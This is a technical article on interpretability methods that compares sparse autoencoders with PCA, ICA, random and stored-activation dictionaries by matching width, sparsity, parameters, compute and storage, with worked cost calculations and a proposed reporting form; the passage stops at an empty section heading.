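# Matching width, parameters and compute when comparing sparse autoencoders with training-free decompositions

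## The methods being compared and the quantities that could be made equal

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to split the internal signals of a larger network into many simpler parts, in the hope that a person can tell what each part stands for. SAEs have been a standard tool since about 2023 in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. They also take a lot of compute to train. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* that the largest SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters, have almost five billion parameters. Other methods look for similar parts without that training, using older statistical techniques, random directions, or signals saved from the model itself.

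It is hard to decide which approach works better because they differ in how long they take to set up and to use. An SAE takes a long time to train but then processes each new signal in one quick pass. A method that relies on saved signals can take only minutes to set up, but it may run a slow search each time someone uses it. Any comparison holds some of these quantities equal and lets the others vary, and that choice can change which method performs better.

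### Why researchers decompose activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it produces one activation, a vector of $n$ numbers, for each token. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies small open models, including Pythia-70M, where $n$ is 512. Most researchers in this area read activations from the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output.

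The $n$ numbers can rarely be interpreted one at a time, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Cunningham and colleagues give superposition as one possible cause. In superposition, the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in the space instead of its own neuron. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, so some features must overlap and interfere with each other. This interference is tolerable only if few features are active at once.

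If that picture is right, an activation is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$x \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_m d_m, \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ of the weights } a_i \text{ nonzero.}$$

The list is a dictionary, each direction $d_i$ is an atom, $m$ is the dictionary size and $k$ is the sparsity (many papers write $L_0$). A dictionary is overcomplete when $m$ is larger than $n$. This makes room for the extra features, but many different sets of weights then give the same activation, and with thousands of atoms there are too many combinations of $k$ atoms to try them all. So each method needs both a source of atoms and an encoder, which is a procedure that turns an activation into weights. The methods differ in both, and in the resources they require.

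### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE learns its atoms and its encoder together. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the encoder computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $b_{\text{enc}}$ is a vector of $m$ offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The result is a list of $m$ weights. The decoder turns them back into an activation:

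$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The $m$ columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the atoms. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets by gradient descent to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The squared term measures reconstruction error. The term $S$ penalises weights that are not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. In the original SAEs, $S$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values (the L1 norm). This has the side effect of shrinking weights that ought to be large. Counting the nonzero weights would measure sparsity directly, but the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimise it.

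The main variants differ in how they control sparsity. A ReLU SAE sets negative weights to zero and uses the L1 penalty to keep the number of positive weights small. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest weights and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each atom, zeroes any weight below it, and penalises the number of active atoms.

This difference matters for fair comparison because a researcher can set $k$ directly only in the TopK design. With ReLU and JumpReLU, $k$ depends on the chosen $\lambda$. Leask and colleagues complain that the original JumpReLU evaluation compared the SAEs nearest to a target sparsity, even though their actual sparsity differed significantly.

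Dictionary size can also overstate how many atoms an SAE uses, because some atoms stop firing during training and no longer contribute to any reconstruction. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) cites an SAE with 34 million atoms of which only 12 million were alive. In the paper's own experiments, up to 90% of atoms died without countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7% died in the largest SAE, which had 16 million atoms.

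### Alternatives that skip the training

"Training-free" means here that nobody trains the dictionary by gradient descent. The method may still need data, a fitting procedure and disk space.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. It fits these directions to data quickly, using a closed-form solution. It returns at most $n$ directions, so its dictionary is never overcomplete.

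Independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions whose weights are statistically independent. It also fits its directions to data, usually by a slower iterative procedure. In its conventional form it also finds at most $n$ directions, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Interest in ICA has revived recently, and *ICA Lens* (2026) proposes it as a way to avoid training another dictionary.

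Random directions take the least compute to produce of any atoms. A researcher can choose any $m$ and draw that many vectors without fitting anything. Some experiments freeze part of an SAE at random values, but these hybrids still need compute to train the rest.

A dictionary's atoms can be stored activations that the model produced on some text. ITDA builds its dictionary this way, adding an activation whenever the existing atoms reconstruct it badly. This needs no gradients, but it involves running the model over text to collect activations (harvesting) and storing the chosen ones.

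A few methods don't even require collecting activations. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) takes a dictionary from one of the model's frozen weight matrices, without using any text or running the model. PCA, by contrast, can use a lot of data. In *SAEBench*, a widely used suite of SAE evaluations, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) fitted their PCA baseline on 200 million activations.

The amount of data can also differ between methods in one comparison, which is easy to miss. Cunningham and colleagues gave PCA as much data as their SAEs, but they ran ICA on only about 4 million residual-stream activations because it converged slowly. Their SAE atoms were more interpretable than ICA's in most layers, though some of that gap may come from ICA's smaller sample.

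### Matching pursuit, worked by hand

PCA's directions also serve as its encoder, because they are perpendicular and don't interfere with each other. When atoms overlap and there is no trained encoder, choosing which atoms to use requires a search, usually matching pursuit (1993). Matching pursuit picks the atom that best matches the unexplained part of the input, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats until it has used $k$ atoms.

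In a two-dimensional example, the dictionary has three atoms of length one, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). It is overcomplete because it has more atoms than dimensions. The activation is (3, 2) and $k$ is 2. The match between an atom and the unexplained part of the activation is their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates.

| Step | Unexplained part | Match with A | Match with B | Match with C | Pick and weight | What remains |
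|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | 3 | 2 | 3.4 | C, 3.4 | (0.96, −0.72) |
| 2 | (0.96, −0.72) | 0.96 | −0.72 | 0 | A, 0.96 | (0, −0.72) |

The reconstruction is 3.4 × C + 0.96 × A = (3, 2.72). The squared length of the activation is 13, and the squared length of the remainder is 1.44 after one step and about 0.52 after two. The first step therefore accounts for 89% of the activation's squared length, and the two steps together account for 96%.

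The search could have matched (3, 2) exactly with two atoms, as 3 × A + 2 × B. It missed this because it picked C first, as the best single match, and it never revises earlier choices. A variant called orthogonal matching pursuit recalculates all the chosen weights after each pick. Here it would settle on 2.5 × C + 1.5 × A, which is also exact, but it needs more arithmetic per step. Leask and colleagues describe the plain search in their text, but their pseudocode calls the orthogonal variant.

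The same example shows why an SAE needs a trained encoder. Suppose a one-pass encoder reused the atoms, computed the three matches once and kept the two largest. It would give C a weight of 3.4 and A a weight of 3, so the reconstruction would be (5.04, 2.72). This overshoots because the weights count the overlap between A and C twice, and it accounts for only 64% of the activation's squared length. Matching pursuit avoids the double counting by subtracting each chosen atom's contribution before computing the matches again. This takes $k$ passes through the whole dictionary for each activation, whereas an SAE makes one pass with an encoder that has learned during training to compensate for overlap.

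### How researchers score a decomposition

Researchers want an SAE's directions to "align with semantically meaningful features" (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026). Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so all the usual scores measure this alignment only indirectly.

Explained variance is the simplest. It compares the reconstruction error with the error of always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$, summed over many activations:

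$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}.$$

Gao and colleagues report the fraction on the right as normalised mean squared error. A method scores better on both versions by capturing large variations, whether or not the model uses them. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which 593 of an SAE's atoms lay near one high-variance direction, yet disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output.

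The cross-entropy loss score tests behaviour instead. Cross-entropy measures how badly a language model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The experimenter replaces activations with their reconstructions while the model runs, and computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ is the loss with reconstructions in place, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace the activations (zero-ablation). A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

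The score depends heavily on the floor $H_0$. Suppose the normal loss is 3.0 and reconstructions raise it to 3.3. With a zero-ablation loss of 12, the score is 0.97. If replacing activations with their average instead of zeros gave a loss of 6, the same reconstructions would score 0.90. Zero ablation can make reconstructions look better than they are. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 98.2% on GPT-4 by this measure, yet the model with reconstructions in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

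Sparse probing tests whether a few atoms are enough to detect a known concept, such as the language of a text or a person's profession. Karvonen and colleagues find the atoms whose average weight differs most between texts with and without the concept, keep the top one, two or five, and train a simple classifier on those alone. (Papers also call the number of atoms kept $k$, but it is unrelated to the sparsity of the decomposition.) High accuracy means that a few atoms capture the concept. On their 35 yes-or-no tasks, SAEs clearly beat a classifier that uses raw coordinates of the activation, but the scores of different SAEs fell in a narrow range, so the test is poor at distinguishing methods of similar quality.

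Automated interpretability scoring uses a language model in place of a human reader. The model is given passages on which an atom is active, writes a description of the atom, and uses that description to predict where else the atom will be active. Cunningham and colleagues score the correlation between predicted and actual weights. Karvonen and colleagues score accuracy on 14 passages, 10 of them drawn at random, so a model that predicted "inactive" for every passage could be right about 71% of the time. The two scores are not comparable. Gao and colleagues warn that overly broad descriptions can score well. For example, "stop" scored well as the description of a unit that was active only on "don't stop" and "can't stop".

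None of these scores means much unless sparsity is reported with it. The PCA baseline in *SAEBench* reconstructs activations perfectly because it uses about as many directions as the activation has dimensions. Gao and colleagues observe that, at the opposite extreme, an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every possible activation with $k = 1$ by having an atom for each, but would reveal no structure.

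### What a comparison can hold equal

Researchers most often match sparsity and dictionary size, but they could also match at least five other settings. In the table, a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers.

| Quantity | What it counts | What can still differ when it is equal |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size | Atoms available | Dead atoms count as much as live ones; PCA and conventional ICA cannot go above $n$ |
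| Sparsity | Atoms used per activation | The number of atoms to choose from |
| Parameters | Numbers in the finished method | An SAE usually has an encoder matrix as well as its atoms, so matching pursuit gets about twice as many atoms for the same total |
| Training tokens | Activations used to make the dictionary | A wider SAE does more arithmetic on each one |
| Training compute | FLOPs spent on making the dictionary | The total may or may not include harvesting |
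| Inference compute | FLOPs needed to decompose one activation | The cost of making the dictionary |
| Storage | Bytes kept on disk | Random atoms can come from a short seed; stored activations cannot |

Matching one quantity often leaves another unequal. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of 4,000 to 65,000 atoms on the same 500 million tokens, and they note that FLOPs grow in proportion to dictionary size. Their widest SAEs therefore used about 16 times as much training compute as their narrowest.

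The choice of which quantity to make equal can also reverse a result. Leask and colleagues cropped ITDA's dictionaries to a fixed size to compare them with SAEs on cross-entropy loss score. On two Pythia models, ITDA generally beat ReLU SAEs and lost to TopK SAEs, and on Gemma 2 2B it did substantially worse than the available SAEs. The SAEs that beat ITDA at equal dictionary size had trained on hundreds of millions of tokens, while ITDA had used 1.2 million.

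With 1.2 million tokens for each method, the order would probably flip, putting ITDA ahead of the SAE. The *SAEBench* training recipe uses 2,048 activations per step and raises the learning rate from zero over the first 1,000 steps, so an SAE on that budget would stop near step 586, while the learning rate was still rising. A recipe designed for short runs would do better. The flip is an inference from these settings, not a measured result. With 500 million tokens each, the SAE should be ahead again, since ITDA had already reached its best performance at 1.2 million.

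## Counting the costs and choosing what to hold equal

To work out how a result would change under a different matching rule, a reader needs to know how many numbers each method stores, how much arithmetic it takes to encode one activation, and how much it takes to make the dictionary. All three depend on the activation's length $n$, the dictionary size $m$ and the sparsity $k$. The running example uses $n$ = 2,304 (the length of Gemma 2 2B's activations), $m$ = 16,384 (a common dictionary size) and $k$ = 40. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers SAEs of this size on that model, trained on 500 million activations by default, so the example SAE is trained on the same number.

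### Numbers stored

An SAE has an encoder matrix and a decoder matrix with $mn$ weights each, plus $m$ encoder offsets and $n$ decoder offsets:

$$2mn + m + n = 75{,}516{,}160.$$

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) lists the same matrix shapes for its SAEs. Most design variants barely change the total. The paper's gated SAEs, for example, have two extra vectors of 16,384 numbers each, which add 0.04%. But sharing one matrix between encoder and decoder cuts the total to 37.8 million. Cunningham and colleagues did this, while Gao and colleagues kept two matrices, starting the encoder's directions parallel to the decoder's and letting them diverge during training.

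A dictionary of stored activations needs $mn$ numbers, or 37.7 million. It has no second matrix because matching pursuit compares the input with the same vectors it uses to build the reconstruction.

PCA stores $n$ directions of length $n$ and the average activation, for a total of $n^2 + n$, or 5.3 million, numbers. ICA's directions are generally not perpendicular, so it needs one matrix to compute scores from an activation and another to rebuild the activation. *ICA Lens* stores both, for a total of $2n^2 + n$, or 10.6 million, numbers, although the second matrix can be computed from the first. Its dictionary can also have fewer than $n$ components, because the fitting procedure halves the number of components and tries again when a layer fails to converge.

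A random dictionary has $mn$ numbers when written out in full. If the software can regenerate the same vectors, a single seed is enough.

### Arithmetic to encode one activation

Papers count arithmetic in two ways. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on language-model design, states the more common convention, which counts each multiplication and each addition as one FLOP. A matrix product with $M$ outputs, each summed over $K$ terms, therefore takes $2MK$ FLOPs. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the compute for a TopK SAE as $n(m + k)$, which counts a multiplication and its addition as one operation. For the example, this gives 37.8 million operations, compared with 75.7 million FLOPs under the first convention. Mixing the two conventions would make identical SAEs appear to differ twofold in compute.

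Under the first convention, an SAE computes $m$ dot products of length $n$, which takes $2mn$ FLOPs, or 75.5 million. Rebuilding the activation from $k = 40$ atoms adds only $2kn$ FLOPs, or 0.2 million.

In the pseudocode from Leask and colleagues, matching pursuit recomputes all $m$ dot products at each of its $k$ steps. This takes $2kmn$ FLOPs, or 3.02 billion, which is 40 times as many as the SAE uses. Faster versions exist, but the plain version is the natural starting point.

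The orthogonal variant takes only slightly more compute, because nearly all the work is comparing the unexplained part with 16,384 atoms. Recalculating the chosen atoms' weights from scratch after every pick adds roughly 100 million FLOPs, about 3% of the search compute. Updating the previous solution instead adds about 7 million.

PCA and ICA each require one multiplication by an $n$-by-$n$ matrix. This takes $2n^2$ FLOPs, or 10.6 million, which is a seventh of what the SAE takes to encode.

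### Arithmetic to make the dictionary

Training an SAE on one activation takes six large matrix products when the software treats every matrix as dense. Two run the encoder and the decoder. Gao and colleagues list the other four, which compute gradients for the decoder, the weights on the atoms, the encoder, and an offset subtracted from the input. Each product takes $2mn$ FLOPs, so the total is $12mn$, or 453 million FLOPs. An SAE without the input offset could skip the sixth product. The usual estimate of three times the forward pass also gives $12mn$, because the forward pass takes $4mn$.

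Most of this arithmetic is multiplication by zero, since only $k$ atoms are active. Gao and colleagues wrote software that skips the zeros, which leaves the encoder's forward pass as the only dense product. In the limit of extreme sparsity, this cuts compute sixfold, to about $2mn$. Their loss term for reviving dead atoms adds back about 10%.

Building a dictionary of stored activations requires running matching pursuit on each new activation to see whether the existing atoms can reconstruct it. This takes at most $2kmn$ operations per activation, and fewer while the dictionary is still small. That can be 6.7 times as much arithmetic per activation as dense SAE training, so the method saves compute only by needing fewer activations.

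PCA takes $2n^2$ operations per activation, plus a final step whose compute doesn't grow with the number of activations. ICA takes about $4n^2$ operations per activation in every iteration. With a million activations, *ICA Lens* took 2,741 iterations for the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, or about 230 per layer. The table assumes a layer of Gemma would need about 230 too.

| Method | Numbers stored | FLOPs to encode one activation | FLOPs to make the dictionary |
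|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | $2mn + m + n$ = 75.5 million | $2mn$ = 75.5 million | $12mn$ per activation; 2.3 × 10¹⁷ for 500 million |
| Stored activations, matching pursuit | $mn$ = 37.7 million | $2kmn$ = 3.02 billion | At most $2kmn$ per activation; 3.6 × 10¹⁵ for 1.2 million |
| ICA | $2n^2 + n$ = 10.6 million | $2n^2$ = 10.6 million | $4n^2$ per activation per iteration; about 5 × 10¹⁵ for 1 million |
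| PCA | $n^2 + n$ = 5.3 million | $2n^2$ = 10.6 million | $2n^2$ per activation; 2.1 × 10¹⁵ for 200 million |
| Random atoms, matching pursuit | $mn$ = 37.7 million, or a seed | $2kmn$ = 3.02 billion | Only the drawing of $mn$ random numbers |

The last column leaves out harvesting, which can cost more than everything in it.

The row for random atoms applies only when nobody trains an encoder for them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze an SAE's decoder at random directions and trained the rest. Freezing the decoder removes one of the six matrix products, saving at most a sixth of the dense arithmetic. The paper reports about 12 hours on one A100 GPU for every model. The experiment is a control for whether learned directions matter, and its training compute can't be used to judge the compute that training-free methods need.

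### One SAE, four different opponents

How many atoms should a stored dictionary have when it competes with the SAE in the example? The answer depends on what is equal.

| Quantity held equal | Atoms in the stored dictionary | Numbers stored | Encoding cost relative to the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 32,768 | 75.5 million | 80 times |
| Dictionary size | 16,384 | 37.7 million | 40 times |
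| Encoding cost | About 410 | 0.9 million | Equal |
| Training arithmetic | Up to about 1 million | 2.4 billion | 2,500 times |

If the two methods have equal parameters, the stored dictionary gets twice as many atoms as the SAE, because it can use the encoder matrix's parameters for atoms. Using the parameters in the SAE's offsets as well would add eight more. If they have equal encoding compute, the stored dictionary gets only $m/k$ atoms, or 16,384/40 ≈ 410, because encoding takes 40 passes through it.

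A dictionary of 410 atoms spans at most 410 of the 2,304 dimensions, so it is not overcomplete and cannot reconstruct anything outside that span. At $k$ = 40, the SAE would need more than 92,160 atoms for a stored dictionary with the same encoding compute to be overcomplete. Raising $k$ shrinks the stored dictionary further, to 205 atoms at $k$ = 80 and 102 at $k$ = 160, values that *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* uses for several of its designs. The researcher could instead keep all 16,384 atoms and stop the search after one step, but then each activation would be represented by a single atom.

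The figure for training arithmetic assumes that the stored dictionary is built by searching 1.2 million activations, the number Leask and colleagues used, and that the search uses the SAE's entire dense budget. That budget allows about 1,024,000 atoms, so the dictionary would keep most of the activations searched. A more sensible use of the same budget would be to keep 16,384 atoms and search 75 million activations, though Leask and colleagues found no further gain beyond 1.2 million. Software that skips zeros reduces the SAE's budget sixfold, which reduces the 1,024,000 atoms and the 75 million activations by the same factor.

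PCA and ICA have at most 2,304 atoms under every rule. Spare parameters or compute can allow more data or more iterations, but not more directions. *ICA Lens* splits each ICA score into a positive and a negative side, which gives a classifier up to 4,608 features to choose from, but these still come from at most 2,304 directions.

So a researcher could truthfully report having "matched" an SAE with a stored dictionary of either 410 or 32,768 atoms, but the two experiments would have little in common. Which size to use depends on what the researcher wants to know.

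### Which atoms are better: equal dictionary size and sparsity

When $m$ and $k$ are equal, both methods describe an activation by choosing the same number of atoms from lists of the same length. The information in that choice is the logarithm of the number of possible sets. Choosing 40 atoms takes about 185 bits from a list of 410, 401 bits from 16,384 and 441 bits from 32,768. A method with a longer list can therefore reconstruct better simply because its choice of atoms carries more information, even if the atoms are no more meaningful. Only the rule that holds $m$ and $k$ equal removes this advantage. Gao and colleagues raise the same objection to their own results across widths, where they say that comparing reconstruction error is "not a fair comparison".

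On some scores, a mismatch in sparsity distorts a comparison more than a mismatch in width. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports probing accuracy with a single atom for SAEs with about 16,000 and 32,000 atoms. With 22 atoms active, the wider SAE raised accuracy from 73.4% to 73.8%, and with 40 or 41 active, both widths scored 75.2%. At the smaller width, going from 22 to 445 active atoms raised accuracy from 73.4% to 77%. For this test at least, matching sparsity closely matters more than matching width exactly.

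Exact matching is awkward because ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs have no fixed sparsity and an uncropped ITDA dictionary has no fixed size. To handle the varying sparsity, Gao and colleagues interpolated between measured points to estimate each SAE's error at the target sparsity. For a comparison with matching pursuit, it is easier to measure the SAE's average sparsity and run the search for that many steps. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which studies SAEs that use matching pursuit as their encoder, shows that the number of steps can change after training and that further steps keep refining the reconstruction. TopK SAEs are less flexible. When Gao and colleagues raised $k$ after training, the error fell slightly and then rose substantially.

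The main weakness of this rule is that it doesn't separate the quality of the atoms from the quality of the encoder. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes an SAE's encoder as amortised inference: training produces a fast approximation that replaces a separate search for each activation. The encoder may therefore miss the best weights for its own atoms. Matching pursuit isn't exact either, but it searches the dictionary 40 times per activation. A stored dictionary could beat an SAE on reconstruction despite having worse atoms, because its encoder is better.

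In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) found evidence of this confusion when comparing an ordinary SAE with an Expander SAE, in which each atom has only a few nonzero coordinates. At equal parameter count, part of the remaining gap came from the one-pass encoder and not from the atoms. The obvious remedy is to run the same search on both dictionaries, which Leask and colleagues credit Nanda and colleagues with proposing in 2024 as a quick way to evaluate SAE decoders. This separates the effect of the atoms from that of the encoder, but it also tests the SAE in a form that most people don't use, so a paper should report the SAE's score with its own encoder as well.

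Comparing PCA or ICA with an SAE at equal width requires shrinking the SAE to 2,304 atoms. *ICA Lens* instead holds equal the number of features that a classifier may read or an experimenter may remove. It also includes Matryoshka SAEs, which learn to reconstruct at several dictionary sizes and so can be cut down to a smaller one. ICA did better than the public SAEs when the experimenter removed few features, but the SAEs matched or overtook it as the number grew. Matching the number of features used makes sense for an analyst who can inspect only a handful of directions, but it doesn't show which complete dictionary is better.

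### What to build: equal training budget

A laboratory that wants to study a new model has limited compute, so when it chooses a method, it hardly matters which one would perform better with resources the laboratory doesn't have. Leask and colleagues built stored dictionaries for Llama 3.1 405B on a consumer GPU when open SAEs existed only for models of up to 27 billion parameters. An equal-width comparison on that model would have needed an SAE that nobody had trained.

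This rule also lets a method benefit from using little compute. If one SAE takes as much compute as 60 stored dictionaries, the laboratory can use the same compute to cover 60 layers or test 60 settings with stored dictionaries. For the example, the formulas give a ratio of 62 to 1 when the SAE's software treats its matrices as dense, and about 10 to 1 when it skips zeros.

The best reason to distrust matching by measured training time is that faster code might change which method wins without changing the atoms. Gao and colleagues say that a naive implementation could be ten times slower than theirs at the largest scales. Measured times also depend on which runs a paper compares. Leask and colleagues say ITDA trains in 1% of an SAE's time, but their own timings on GPT-2 Small are 8 minutes for ITDA and two to eight hours for an SAE, which works out to about 2% to 7%.

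It is also unclear which steps the compute budget should include. Harvesting is the largest disputed item, but evaluation can also be disputed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports about 84 H100-hours for training its language-model SAEs and roughly 500 to 650 for evaluating snapshots of them. Few projects evaluate so many snapshots, but in one that does, eliminating training would save less than a fifth of the compute.

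Gao and colleagues trained SAEs to the lowest error they could reach with a given amount of compute, as developers do with language models, but called this approach "arguably unprincipled". Developers want a language model's predictions for their own sake. An SAE's reconstructions are only a means of finding atoms, and changing the width may be the way to lower the error with the least compute. A comparison at equal compute should therefore also fix sparsity and report each method's final width.

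Some researchers fix compute and reconstruction quality and let sparsity vary. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that compute-matched Gated SAEs, which determine whether an atom is active separately from how strongly it activates, use about half as many active atoms as competing methods for the same reconstruction quality at many sites in a model. Comparing this way prevents either method from scoring better by using more atoms per activation.

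### What to run over a large body of text: equal inference cost

Encoding compute adds up when someone searches a billion tokens for a concept or monitors a model in constant use. In the example, encoding a billion activations takes 7.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs with the SAE, about a third of the compute used to train it, and 3.0 × 10¹⁸ with matching pursuit, 13 times the SAE's training compute. At this scale, a comparison that counted only the compute for making the dictionary would favour the method that uses more compute overall.

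The rule matters little for a study that decomposes 10,000 activations and then spends weeks interpreting them. The whole search takes about 3 × 10¹³ FLOPs, which a modern GPU can finish in seconds. Cutting the stored dictionary to 410 atoms would severely weaken the method and save only those seconds.

Even for large jobs, the factor of 40 overstates the difference in total compute, because the language model also has to run to produce the activations. Gemma 2 2B has about two billion parameters, each used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a full pass takes about 4 billion FLOPs. Adding the SAE brings this to 4.1 billion, and adding matching pursuit brings it to 7 billion, which is 1.7 times as much. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) excludes the model's own pass from its measurements because it is identical for every method. That is right for comparing encoders, but an estimate for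 a whole job needs to include it. If the activations are already on disk, the model doesn't have to run and the factor of 40 applies.

FLOP counts can also be a poor guide to running time. Matching pursuit must run its steps in sequence, whereas an SAE does all its comparisons at once. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* found that its architecture took longer to train than expected from its FLOP count, and it reports GPU-hours separately for that reason. The number of steps can also differ between training and testing. In *Beyond SAEs*, an SAE with a matching-pursuit encoder used 10 steps per activation in training but continued until it reached the target sparsity at test time. Reporting only one value of $k$ for such a method would misstate its compute for either training or testing.

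### What to keep or publish: equal storage

Parameter count matters to people who host or download dictionaries because it affects file size. At four bytes per number, the SAE takes 302 megabytes, the stored dictionary 151, ICA 42 and PCA 21. A set covering all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B would take 7.9 gigabytes as SAEs and half that as stored activations. Counting every number also accounts for a large encoder attached to a modest dictionary, which matching width alone would miss.

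Matching parameters is nearly the same rule, and researchers often treat it as a way to match capacity, but it does that poorly. If the SAE in the example used one matrix for both encoder and decoder, the stored dictionary would be allowed about 16,392 atoms instead of 32,768, although the SAE would still have 16,384.

On Qwen2.5-3B, Mendoza-Smith's expander SAE had seven nonzero values per atom and 1/293 as many learned decoder values as a dense SAE. It kept 84% of the dense SAE's cross-entropy loss score. The main experiments, on Pythia-70M, used only 200,000 training tokens, so the dense baselines may have been undertrained. An expander SAE with the example's dimensions would have about 133,000 learned values. A stored dictionary with the same number of values would have 58 atoms, and at $k$ = 40 it would use most of them on every activation.

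Matching storage doesn't work for random atoms. If a seed counts as one number, a random dictionary can be any size without using more storage, though regenerating its vectors takes time. Dictionaries of stored activations, by contrast, may require storing more than the atoms. Equal storage is useful for choosing what to put on a server, but as a test of which method finds better structure, it mostly measures how well each one compresses.

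### A reporting form

No paper can run every comparison, but most could publish enough for readers to estimate the others. Parameter and compute counts alone are insufficient, because a reader who learns that a dictionary matched on parameters or compute would have 410 atoms still needs some idea of how a dictionary of that size performs. The most useful results to report are therefore scores at several dictionary sizes and sparsities, from which readers can interpolate.

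| What to state | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Scores at several values of $m$ and $k$, for every method | Estimate the result at a different match |
| Model, layer and activation length $n$ | Apply the cost formulas |
| Atoms available, atoms alive, and the test for a dead atom | Match on working atoms |
| $k$ in training, $k$ at test time, and the measured average | Correct for unequal sparsity |
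| Numbers stored in atoms, encoder and offsets; bytes per number; any shared matrix or seed | Match on parameters or on bytes |
| Distinct activations used, and passes over them | Match on data |
| FLOPs to make the dictionary, the counting convention, and whether the software skips zeros | Match on training compute |
| Encoder or search variant, and FLOPs per activation | Match on inference cost |
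| Hours, hardware and batch size, for making the dictionary and for encoding | Check the FLOP counts against real time |
| Hours for harvesting, failed runs and evaluation, listed separately | Draw their own boundary around the budget |

Korznikov and colleagues report a few of these entries, namely 73,728 atoms, activations of length 2,304, sparsities from 80 to 320, 500 million training tokens and about 12 hours on one A100. These are enough to calculate that each fully trained SAE has about 340 million parameters and took about 10¹⁸ FLOPs to train with dense matrices, and that at $k$ = 160 a stored dictionary with the same encoding compute would have about 461 atoms. To separate the compute used by the SAE from the compute used to run Gemma, a reader would also need to know how the 12 hours divide between them.

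## Charging for stored activations

A dictionary of $m$ stored activations takes up $mn$ numbers, but a method that uses one usually also stores the larger collection from which it took the atoms, the source text for each atom, and sometimes a search index for finding entries quickly. In its largest documented case, ITDA examined a million activations and kept about 2% of them. HARP, a newer method, keeps all 26 million that it collects. Neither needs gradient training, but either can appear to need little or much storage depending on which of these items a comparison counts.

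### How ITDA chooses its atoms

ITDA begins with a small starting dictionary. Leask and colleagues fill it with the most frequent activations in the data, though their pseudocode also allows a random sample. The procedure then takes the remaining activations in batches and does the following with each one:

1. It encodes the activation with matching pursuit, using at most $k$ of the atoms already in the dictionary.
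2. It computes the squared error of the reconstruction, $\ell(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$.
3. If the error is above a threshold $\tau$, it adds the activation to the dictionary, rescaled to length one. If not, it moves on.

Two nearly identical activations in the same batch can both pass the test, so a further step removes repeated atoms. Each atom's label is the prompt and token that produced it.

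Suppose the dictionary starts with the single atom (1, 0), $k$ is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. The atom reconstructs all of the first activation, (3, 0.5), except (0, 0.5), so the error is 0.25 and the procedure stores nothing. The second activation, (1, 2), has an error of 4, so the procedure stores it. The third, (2, 3), points in nearly the same direction as the new atom, so the error is only 0.2 and the procedure stores nothing. If (2, 3) had arrived before (1, 2), the procedure would have stored (2, 3) and skipped (1, 2), so the same three activations can produce different dictionaries. Leask and colleagues suspect that the order of the data could be very important for language models, and list it as something to refine.

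The procedure is also more likely to store long activations, because the threshold applies to absolute error, not relative error. A dictionary that contains the direction of (2, 3) reconstructs (1, 2) with an error of about 0.08. Its error on (10, 20) is 7.7, so the procedure stores it, even though it points in the same direction as (1, 2) and the existing atom explains 98.5% of the squared length of each.

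The number of atoms depends on the threshold and the amount of text, and is not set directly. A lower threshold gives a larger dictionary with smaller errors, and more text can add atoms because it may include activations that the existing dictionary cannot reconstruct. One million activations from layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B yielded 17,939 atoms.

### Results against SAEs on language models

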